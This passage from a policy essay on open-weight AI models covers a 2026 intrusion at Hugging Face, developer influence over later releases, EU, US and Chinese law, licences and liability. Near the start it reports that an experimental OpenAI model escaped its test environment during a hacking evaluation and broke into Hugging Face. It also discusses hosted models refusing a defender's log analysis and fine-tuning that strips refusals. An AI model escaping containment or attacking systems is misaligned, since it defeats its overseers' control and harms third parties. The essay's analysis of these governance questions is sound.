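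Some news reports gave GLM-5.2 a larger part than Hugging Face's own account did. Fortune (2026) wrote that Hugging Face used it to detect the attack, and Baptista and Chen wrote that the company used it to defend itself. According to Hugging Face, its existing monitoring system detected the attack, and the company then used GLM-5.2 to analyse the log. The monitoring system also used a language model, which the company didn't name. GLM-5.2's analysis contributed to the defence, since a company needs to know which credentials to replace, but it didn't stop the intruder.

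Hugging Face did not need Z.ai's approval to use GLM-5.2, because Z.ai had published the weights a month earlier, on 16 June. If the model had been available only through Z.ai's servers, the team would have had to send its stolen credentials to another company during the break-in, and that company might also have refused. GLM-5.2 can refuse requests itself, but its refusals had never stopped it from building exploits in CAISI's tests, so it is not surprising that it processed a log.

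Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI revealed that the intruder was one of its own experimental models, which had escaped from a test environment during an internal evaluation of hacking ability. The attacker was therefore a model of which OpenAI still held the only copies, rather than a modified download, and OpenAI had failed to contain it despite having all the powers of a hosting firm.

Hugging Face distributes open models as a business and signed Nvidia's letter eight days after its disclosure, so it had an interest in this story, but its account was fairly restrained. It wrote that the episode was "not an argument against safety measures on hosted models" and advised defenders to have a capable model ready on their own machines before an attack.

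That advice suits large companies better than small ones. GLM-5.3, which has the same base as GLM-5.2, has 753 billion parameters, so its weights take up about 377 gigabytes even at half a byte per parameter. A small company would probably have to rent the model from a host, so it would have to send out the credentials after all and accept the host's rules.

OpenMined draws a different lesson from the refusals. The hosted models could read the log, but their providers couldn't check who was asking. If Hugging Face could have proved that the log came from its own systems and that an authorised team was studying it, a provider could have made an exception. OpenMined is developing technology for this kind of proof, so it has something to gain from the argument. But Anthropic's programme for vetted organisations already works on a similar principle without the technology. The incident proves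 that hosted services can fail a legitimate user at a bad moment, but open weights may not be the only solution.

The case also doesn't show that the guardrails should have been looser. An attacker might submit the same code with the same explanation as Hugging Face, and the provider has to set one policy for both. The hosted models blocked the code that evening, as other principals wanted, to Hugging Face's detriment, but those principals had no say over GLM-5.2.

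### The developer's next model

Z.ai earned nothing directly from Hugging Face's use of GLM-5.2, but it got publicity. Reuters and Axios both retold the episode when they reported on GLM-5.3 in August, a useful time for Z.ai because it had a new model to sell. This is a small example of the outside reward that can make a free release worthwhile.

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 59 days after it published GLM-5.2. It kept the same base model and made all the improvements through further training. Everyone who had downloaded GLM-5.2 therefore had much the same starting point, but they lacked Z.ai's method and equipment. Z.ai trained the model on long tasks in simulated workspaces, and it used AI agents to build them because it needed more workspaces than its staff could make. It also had to check the programs that graded the model's work, and it accepted a grader only if it passed a correct solution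 and failed an unfinished one.

Few holders could repeat this, so most who want a better model will wait for Z.ai's next one, which will carry Z.ai's new choices. A developer can't change copies of an old model, but it can give people a reason to replace them by releasing a better one. This influence is strongest over holders who need the latest abilities.

The shared base also shows a limit of testing before release. OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss-120b better at hacking had barely worked, whereas Z.ai's further training more than tripled the number of ExploitGym tasks that its model completed in six hours. Unlike a typical fine-tuner, Z.ai knew its own model and had its own training tools. Its training covered general programming as well as hacking, which may be why it worked. The weaknesses that held gpt-oss-120b back were mostly general, and long, varied tasks could help correct them.

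GLM-5.2 thus had much more potential for hacking than any test of the released model would have shown. A developer that publishes one model also gives up part of its control over the next. If Z.ai had decided in August to keep GLM-5.3 private for good, other people would still have had the base, and anyone with a comparable training programme could have used it to build a similar model.

Z.ai can also keep some influence through its official hosted version. Shen (2026), in *Zhipu AI's new tool turns GLM-5.2 into agent amid Anthropic rivalry*, reported on 2 July that the company had released a harness for GLM-5.2 (software that lets the model use tools and work through a task) and promotions to attract programmers. Anyone could already run GLM-5.2 elsewhere, but when users choose Z.ai's service for convenience, the firm is again the agent. Z.ai also plans to add code auditing to its programming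 product, which should attract more of these users.

Concern for its reputation may make a developer more careful between releases. Moonshot cut hacking material from K3.1 Pro's training data before it published the weights in November, a few weeks after the reports on GLM-5.3. Moonshot may have been responding to a rival's trouble, or it may have made the decision months earlier for its own reasons, and one release isn't enough evidence to tell which.

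### If the releases stop

A developer that publishes weights regularly can also threaten to stop. Existing copies would keep working, but no better versions would follow, which worries people who build on open weights. Suppose a company runs an open model three months behind the best closed one, and no further open models appear. A year later, its model is fifteen months behind. The company can fine-tune it but has no new base model to move to, so it may face an expensive switch to a hosted service.

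How much it matters that a model is frozen depends on the task. A hospital that uses one to summarise letters may be content with it for years, but Hugging Face's security team would not be, because the attackers they face will have newer models.

The threat gives a developer little power over small holders, even those who badly want the next model. Suppose 1,000 companies would each gain $20,000 from a successor that costs the developer $10 million. Together they would gain $20 million, twice the cost, but no single company's payment would decide whether the developer goes ahead, so each would rather let the others pay. The developer has more power over large hosts because there are few of them, each has a lot to lose, and it can negotiate with them one at a time, as Moonshot did over Kimi K3.

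Stopping open releases also has to make sense for the developer. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, gives several reasons why Chinese start-ups release open-weight models. Open releases attract attention when the companies are seeking investors and staff. A shortage of chips also makes it hard for them to serve users and train the next model at the same time. A company that can't serve everyone who wants its model loses less by letting them run it themselves, so its threat to stop releasing weights is not very convincing.

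Rivals further weaken a developer's threat to stop releasing open weights. While Meta was withholding the weights of Muse Spark, people who wanted open weights could use Chinese models, and Meta later published an open version. A developer that stops releasing weights may well resume, and its absence matters less if other developers are publishing models that are just as good.

A government can stop many developers from releasing weights at once. Webster argues that Beijing certainly has the power to stop Chinese companies from publishing weights, but has not yet decided how to balance openness against control. In a July speech, President Xi Jinping called for both encouraging open source and ensuring "security and controllability". Webster infers from the releases of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 that officials did not consider the risk unacceptable. He doubts that fear of dissidents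 would change their minds, since the state already monitors the Chinese internet closely, but he thinks that cyber threats to Chinese interests could. He was writing three days after Z.ai announced GLM-5.3, which the government also allowed to be released. That decision is some evidence of what officials would accept in August, but not of whether they will accept the release of a stronger model.

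OpenMined mentions reports that Beijing is considering restrictions on overseas access to its most capable systems, and that the US administration is weighing restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. An American rule could stop law-abiding companies in the United States from using Chinese models that everyone else could still download, while a Chinese rule against publication would cut off the supply of new models for everyone. Chinese models accounted for more than half of the downloads that Lambert and Brand counted, so holders in many countries, who have no vote in Beijing and little to offer it, would have fewer strong successors to choose from.

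Some users are preparing by training their own models instead of using other people's weights. In *Project Greenhouse*, Lin, Sharifymoghaddam and colleagues (2026) trained a reranker from scratch at the University of Waterloo, using only public data and a handful of graphics chips. A reranker sorts search results by how well they answer a query, and theirs performs about as well as rerankers built on open-weight models. They don't count a model built on open weights as fully open and sovereign if the training data and methods behind those weights are private.

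A team that needs such a component can therefore avoid depending on any developer's next release. Lin and colleagues deliberately left out programming and general reasoning, and don't try to compete with the leading laboratories. Someone who uses GLM-5.3 to write software has no comparable alternative, and will depend on Z.ai, its rivals and their governments for future releases.

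## Whom the law addresses when the developer can no longer act

The developer firm is the obvious party to regulate for a hosted model, but not for copies that other people have downloaded. Legislators can impose duties on the firm before release, while it still has the only copies, or on the people who have copies afterward.

| Party | European Union | United States | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer before release | Documentation, a copyright policy and a summary of training data; safety testing for the most capable models | Published safety plans in some states; bills in Congress would add outside checks or approval | Draft export rules on some AI technologies |
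| Fine-tuner | Model duties after a very large modification; product liability after a risky one | Few specific duties | Duties only if it serves the public |
| Host that serves the public | Duties on AI systems, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI | Mostly general law | Duties on content, security and reporting |
| Business that uses a model in its work | Human oversight and records for high-risk uses | Mostly general law | No duties under the generative AI rules unless it serves the public |
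| Private user | No duties under the AI Act for purely personal use | General law | No duties under the generative AI rules |

The law's detailed duties fall mainly on developers before release and on companies that serve the public. Fine-tuners and private users have few duties specific to AI, although they make many of the choices that matter after release.

### The provider in European law

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has separate rules for models and the systems that people build with them. The provider of a general-purpose model is whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the European market under their own name, even for free. Since August 2025, providers of new models have had to keep technical documentation for regulators, inform businesses that build on the model, adopt a copyright compliance policy and publish a summary of the training data. Providers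 outside the EU must also appoint a representative inside it.

Providers of free and open-source models don't have to supply the technical documentation or the information for other businesses, and they don't need a representative. They still need the copyright policy and the training summary, which makes sense because people can't tell from published weights what text a model was trained on.

According to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*, the exemption requires a licence that lets people access, use, modify and distribute the model without commercial restrictions, and a developer who charges for commercial use doesn't qualify. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, under Apache 2.0, meets the licence condition. Moonshot's Kimi K3 probably doesn't, because large hosts need a separate agreement. Collecting personal data in return for access also counts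 as making money from the model, unless the developer uses the data strictly for security. A developer that records who downloads its model, so that it can enforce its terms, could therefore lose the exemption if it uses those records for anything other than security.

Models with systemic risk don't get the exemption. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is in this class. BCLP's *Racing towards the August 2025 EU AI Act compliance deadline* notes that a provider must tell the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has, or will foreseeably have, capabilities high enough to put it in this class. The provider must also test the model, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

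The Commission can also require a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. This power is poorly suited to open-weight releases because a recall would work only if people deleted their copies. The testing duty doesn't depend on their doing so.

In November 2025, the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments meant mainly to simplify the Act and delay its rules for high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring. The package included no change to the open-source exemption for models.

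The Commission's 2025 guidelines give examples of who counts as the provider when several parties handle a model. One example, as BCLP lists it, is a person who uploads a model to an online repository. In the guidelines themselves, that person also developed the model, so a site like Hugging Face doesn't become the provider just by storing the files.

A developer can also try to avoid the European market. According to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*, the developer keeps the model duties when another company builds its model into a product for Europe. But if the developer has explicitly excluded distribution there, the guidelines treat the company that brings the product to Europe as the model's provider. Meta's licence terms for the multimodal Llama 4 models, for example, withhold rights from people and companies based in the EU. A company that ignores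 such an exclusion might take on duties for a model whose training data it has never seen.

### One third of the original training

A fine-tuner can also become a provider. According to WilmerHale's *European Commission Issues Guidelines for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), this happens when the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative sign of such a change is the use of more than a third of the original model's training compute.

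If a developer trained a model with 3 × 10²⁴ operations, the threshold for a fine-tuner to become a provider is 10²⁴. A company that fine-tunes the model with 10²¹ operations uses a thousandth of that, so it doesn't become a provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that fine-tuners become providers only in exceptional circumstances. Even then, their duties cover only the modification, so they would have to document their own training data but not the original developer's.

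If a fine-tuner doesn't know how much computing the original model took and can't estimate it, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ for a model with systemic risk, according to the law firm Freshfields. For the model in the example, this would be about 3.3 × 10²², which is 30 times lower than the threshold based on its actual training compute. A developer that keeps its training figures secret can therefore subject its fine-tuners to a stricter threshold, though the company in the example would still be well below it.

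The high threshold has a practical justification. Hugging Face has hundreds of thousands of derivative models, many of them made by individuals, and most change little that would matter to a regulator. If each maker had to write technical documentation, many would stop publishing, and the Commission would learn very little from the documentation it did receive.

But the amount of compute used is a poor measure of how much a fine-tuner has weakened a model's safeguards. The longest attempt by O'Brien and colleagues to restore biology knowledge filtered out of the training data used about 0.06% as many tokens as the original training, and removing refusals usually takes even less training. The guidelines call the compute criterion indicative, so the Commission could argue that a small fine-tune had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. The fine-tuner could reasonably reply that it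 had relied on the published threshold.

The one-third computing threshold doesn't apply to the original developer. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's guide to the guidelines, explains that anything the developer later builds from the same large pretraining run remains the same model, however much computing it uses. On that reading, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, which has the same base as GLM-5.2 but is far better at hacking, is a later stage of one model. If someone else had made the same improvement with less than a third of the original computing, they would probably have had no model duties. European law therefore covers every version the developer makes, but mostly doesn't cover what other people make from the same weights.

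### Product liability from December 2026

The AI Act sets obligations for companies, while the new Product Liability Directive determines who pays when a product injures someone. The directive applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and expressly covers software. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to property that isn't purely for business, or loss of data they don't use professionally. A patient harmed by a dangerous dose that an AI medical assistant recommended may have a claim under the directive, but a company that loses money to a convincing fake invoice written by a model does not.

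The directive does not cover free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. If a university publishes a model on those terms and a company builds it into a product for sale, a customer injured by a defect in the model can claim against the company but not the university.

Whether the exclusion applies is less clear when a business gives weights away. A developer that charges for software, or takes personal data for purposes other than security, compatibility or interoperability, is acting commercially. Moonshot charges large hosts for K3, so it would struggle to claim the exclusion. OpenAI takes no payment for gpt-oss-120b, but free weights may bring customers to its other products, so a court could reasonably decide either way.

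A fine-tuner can become liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then puts it on the market, even if the change is much smaller than the one-third rule requires. Where product-safety law sets no threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the manufacturer's original risk assessment didn't foresee, and creates a new hazard or raises the risk. A company that uses 10²¹ operations to turn a general chatbot into a dosing assistant isn't a model provider under the AI Act, but it may well be a manufacturer under the directive. It can still avoid liability by proving that the defect lay in a part its changes didn't affect, but this is hard to show for a neural network, because fine-tuning it for one task can change its behaviour on others.

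OpenAI fine-tuned gpt-oss for harmful uses before release, so it foresaw in its risk assessment that someone would remove the refusals. If a later model fell under the directive, a fine-tuner who removed its refusals could argue that the change was foreseen and therefore not substantial. A court would probably resist this argument because accepting it would penalize careful testing, but the directive's words about foresight give it some support.

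For the original developer, the most important term is "manufacturer's control". A manufacturer can usually avoid liability by showing that the defect probably didn't exist when the product left its hands. It loses this defence if the defect came from software, a missing safety update or a substantial modification within its control. Control includes being able to supply updates, and authorising or consenting to someone else's modifications.

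A developer plainly controls a model it hosts, but both parts of the definition of control are hard to apply to downloaded weights. The developer can publish a corrected version but can't install it on users' machines, and an open licence permits modification in general without approving any particular change. An injured person could argue that this is enough to establish control. The narrower reading is more convincing, because if general permission amounted to control, the developer would control every derivative model, and the rule that makes independent modifiers liable would hardly ever apply to open software.

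Updates are a closer case. Publishing a fix is easy and helps the holders who want it, so the law could reasonably expect a commercial developer to publish one. An injured person who carelessly ignored the fix might then receive less compensation.

### American bills that act on the developer

California, New York and Illinois have enacted laws on safety plans, transparency and incident reporting for the most capable models, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* explains that California requires each large developer to publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. The plan must describe how the developer protects its unreleased weights, a duty that has no purpose once the developer publishes them.

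*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three more ambitious proposals before Congress, none of which is law. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. The MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer releases an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside companies to test models, including before the companies use them internally. The revised FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards and, like the MONITOR Act, relies on independent organisations to check developers' work.

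The original version of the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), from July 2026, defined deploying a model as making it available to others for use, modification, copying or combination with other software, so publishing the weights was a deployment. Releasing the weights of a model that a company already hosted could also be a "substantial modification" if it called for a new assessment of catastrophic risk. A company that had safely run a model on its own servers for a year could not assume that the old assessment covered releasing the weights for download. According to *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026), a summary by the Office of Rep. Trahan, the regulator has 180 days to write the criteria for such modifications.

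The July text defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, counting both the original training and later fine-tuning. Only developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over the previous three years must publish a safety framework. A company that spends $2 million fine-tuning a published frontier model would not have to publish one, even if the result counts as a frontier model, because its spending is far below the threshold. The EU would also impose no duty on the company, because its training run was small.

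Carnegie Endowment (2025) makes the case for this kind of law, which it calls entity-based. Such a law would cover organisations with certain characteristics, such as large annual spending on AI research, and would regulate how they work rather than individual models. This is sensible for a firm that trains and hosts its own models, because the firm makes most of the important decisions. After an open-weight release, many of those decisions belong to people who spend far too little to be covered, although entity-based rules can still improve the model those people start with.

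MONITOR's approval and SAFE AI's testing would come before release, when a refusal would still keep the only copies of the weights with the firm. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), an announcement from Rep. Sara Jacobs' office, describes SAFE AI's civil penalties and emergency powers without distinguishing open from hosted models, though the difference matters a good deal for the emergency powers. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* describes similar powers in the July bill, which would let the Commerce Secretary order a developer to suspend or restrict a model. A separate bill would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut a model down in some emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Once the weights are public, such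 orders would reach only the developer's own service, so the government would need separate powers over hosts and distribution sites.

SAFE AI would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This rule seems to fit if a downloaded, unmodified model breaks into another company's system while doing an ordinary task. It fits less well if a criminal tells the model to break in, because somebody intended the action. If the model misbehaves after fine-tuning, a court would have to decide whether it is still the developer's model. These questions could arise even if SAFE AI fails, because a House Democrat's draft would more generally make it easier to sue developers for harm, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*.

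Any American law that requires permission to publish weights may also face a constitutional challenge. Vagle (2026), in *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights*, considers it unclear whether weights are speech and advises legislators to include free-speech protections either way. Those protections would probably be clear standards, quick decisions and access to a court, and they would also help a developer with an ordinary commercial complaint.

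### Export controls before and after publication

Export law offers another way to act on a developer, but American rules generally exempt published information, as a Lawfare article on biological data explains. A January 2025 rule on AI covered the weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but likewise excluded published weights, as *The open weight paradox* points out. A laboratory might therefore have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer but not to post them for the whole world. The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule.

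An article on Just Security, a site about national security law, defends leaving open models out of export controls. It argues that restrictions on public information would not fully contain it and would reduce American influence, and that policy should instead match how a developer releases a model to the model's risks. This is persuasive for weights that are already public, but it doesn't rule out controls before publication, which is when a developer has to decide how to release a model.

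Governments can still have some effect by restricting weights while they are private, access to a hosted model, or hardware. The US government imposed the second kind of restriction on Anthropic in June 2026. *Why Washington’s AI Export Control Couldn’t Hold* (2026) reports that officials lifted it nearly three weeks later, after Anthropic agreed to extra safeguards. Such a bargain requires a firm that can add safeguards. An August 2026 article on Just Security found that controls on advanced chipmaking equipment still impose costs and delays, but can no longer decide who leads in AI when open-weight releases spread the technology everywhere. Hardware controls may slow the next model or make a large one harder to run, though small models need little hardware.

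Restricting hosted models also has a drawback. In the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Sen. Schiff, 2026), several senators complained that unpredictable controls on American models give customers more reason to adopt Chinese open-weight ones.

China's draft export rules of 16 October 2026 do almost the reverse of the American order. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that they list 23 AI technologies and cover the overseas deployment of models that contain restricted technology, but not access through websites, apps and programming interfaces. Foreigners could thus keep using a model on a Chinese company's servers, where the company, and through it the government, can still cut off access. Officials want to check transfers that give foreigners a working copy.

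The draft does not ban open weights. The commerce ministry promised simpler licensing for open-source exports and said the controls would not cover technology already public through open-source releases. But Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) describes a stricter category that would prohibit exports of core technology from large models trained on important sensitive national data. How much this restricts future releases depends on which data officials count as important and sensitive. In The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026), the columnist Catherine Thorbecke reads the proposal as a sign that Beijing can stop the flow of open models but has chosen not to for now.

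### The company that serves the Chinese public

China's main rules on generative AI, which date from 2023, apply to companies that offer it to the public in mainland China. They do not cover a company that develops or uses a model without offering it to the public there. A covered company is responsible for the content its service produces. If it finds illegal content, it must stop the service from producing that content, correct the model, for example by further training, and report the matter. If a service could influence public opinion, it also needs a security assessment, and the company must file details of its algorithms with the authorities.

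These duties work much the same whether the company trained the model or downloaded it. A start-up that launches a public chatbot based on Alibaba's Qwen has the weights and can retrain them, so it can do what the rules require. In common agency terms, the host replaces the developer as the agent whom the government can influence.

The rules do little about copies that people run privately, though Webster notes that running the most capable models at full capacity can require hardware worth millions of dollars. The state's internet monitoring covers part of the gap, but it would do little against someone who asks a private copy how to make a pathogen and never posts anything. A Chinese model run abroad is subject to whatever law applies to the local host.

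A country can make it illegal to possess a particular kind of model. Britain's Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in 2025, contained an offence of making, adapting, possessing or supplying an image generator optimised for child sexual abuse material. The offence applies directly to people who hold or fine-tune such a model, so it doesn't require the original developer to act. Such a law is easier to write for a tool with one clearly criminal purpose than for a general language model without refusals, which security researchers and novelists may use lawfully.

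### What a licence can do to a stranger

A developer can also impose its own conditions through a licence, enforced either as a contract or through copyright. A contract binds people who have agreed to it, for instance by accepting terms on a download page, so it may not bind someone who gets a copy from a friend. Copyright doesn't require agreement, and in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* (2008) a US appeals court accepted that the owner of open-source software could use copyright to enforce licence conditions.

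That case was about code that people had written. American copyright protects works with a human author, whereas an automatic training process sets a model's weights. Developers can point to the human choices behind the training, but a court might still find that copyright doesn't protect the weights themselves. A licence would then bind only the people who had accepted it.

Some licences reserve powers that the developer can't use. The CreativeML Open RAIL-M licence, which came with the image generator Stable Diffusion, reserves the right to restrict misuse remotely and to update the model electronically. It also asks users to make reasonable efforts to run the latest version. Someone with a copy on a disconnected computer can ignore these terms without the developer knowing.

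In March 2023, after the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked from a group of approved researchers, Meta sent copyright takedown notices. These targeted the model's distribution, which Meta could see, rather than its use. GitHub removed a project that helped people download the model. Websites often comply with such notices because doing so protects them from liability, so Meta didn't first have to prove in court that it owned a copyright in the weights. The removal made the model a little harder to find, but copies kept circulating.

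A developer can't sue a holder of the weights whom it can't identify. If the holder is known but distant, the developer needs a court with jurisdiction over that person and some prospect of collecting money, and the amount may not justify the legal fees. Moonshot's licence avoids both problems by targeting large cloud companies. These companies also want access to Moonshot's next model, so much of the pressure on them is commercial.

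Licences are also an unreliable way to protect third parties, because the developer decides whether to enforce them. If a licence bans surveillance and a landlord uses the model to spy on tenants, the tenants usually can't sue under a contract between the landlord and the developer. They would need a privacy law, which would protect them equally well without the ban. Applications built on the model also usually drop such restrictions from their own terms, so the landlord may never have seen the ban.

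### Who should answer for a holder's misuse

Suppose a stranger downloads a model, trains away its refusals and uses it to shut down a hospital's computers. Everyone agrees that the stranger is responsible, but people disagree about whether the developer is too.

One side holds that each party should be responsible for the choices it controls. The developer would answer for its training data, tests and defaults, the fine-tuner for removing the refusals, and the user for the attack. Dean W. Ball's draft statute distinguishes open-weight release, hosted access and other "distribution modes", and legislators could use that distinction to give different duties to a firm that still runs its model and one that has released the weights. Supporters can add that a developer of open weights doesn't see how people use its model and can't charge risky users more, so making it pay for the harm they cause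 would mainly discourage publication.

The other side holds that publishing is the decisive act. The developer is a known company, usually with more money and better information than any later holder, and publication is the one choice that nobody can reverse. Kolt's objection to tying liability to control applies here too, since such a rule would reward the developer for giving control away. The developer also can't say that it didn't expect people to remove the model's refusals, since OpenAI and others have repeatedly shown how easy that is.

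The first side's best reply is that a release isn't decisive if the stranger could have used another model. When a similar model is already available, keeping the new one private prevents little harm and deprives honest users of a lot. The other side can answer that every developer could then excuse itself by pointing to the previous release. Wallace and colleagues warned that if each release is judged separately, many small increases in risk can add up to a dangerous one.

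Making a developer pay for all the harm from a release, or for none of it, can lead it to make the wrong decision about publishing. Suppose a release is worth 2 to the developer and 20 to everyone else, and causes expected harm of 8, so that society gains 14. If the developer must pay for all the harm, it loses 6 by publishing, so it keeps the weights private. If it pays for none of the harm, it publishes, but it would also publish if the harm were 40 and society lost 18. The problem is worse than for a hosted model, because a developer that charges its users receives more of the benefit and can better afford to pay for the harm.

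A rule based on carelessness does better in the first case. Suppose tests and stronger filtering would cost the developer 1 and cut the harm from 8 to 5, and the developer is liable only if it skips them. The developer then takes these precautions, publishes and still gains 1, while society gains 16. But if the harm would be 40 even after all reasonable precautions, the rule prevents the release only if a court finds that a careful company wouldn't have published at all.

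This is why the second side has the stronger argument on principle. The developer controls publication as completely as a fine-tuner controls the removal of a refusal, so a rule that assigns responsibility according to control has to cover the decision to publish. That doesn't mean the developer should be liable for every later crime. Its responsibility should be greatest when it was the first to make a dangerous ability freely available and had evidence of the danger, and smallest when holders already had an equivalent or added the ability themselves. Courts would need good evidence of what other models could do at release, which pre-release tests can supply if the developer keeps the results.

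A fair division of blame does little to compensate the hospital if nobody can find the stranger. European product liability lets an injured person recover the full amount from any one of several liable manufacturers, who can then try to recover shares from the others. Where a developer and a fine-tuner are both liable, the developer would have to pay the fine-tuner's share whenever the fine-tuner was bankrupt or anonymous. A developer that expects this has a reason to know who is modifying its models, but that is very hard once anyone can download the weights.
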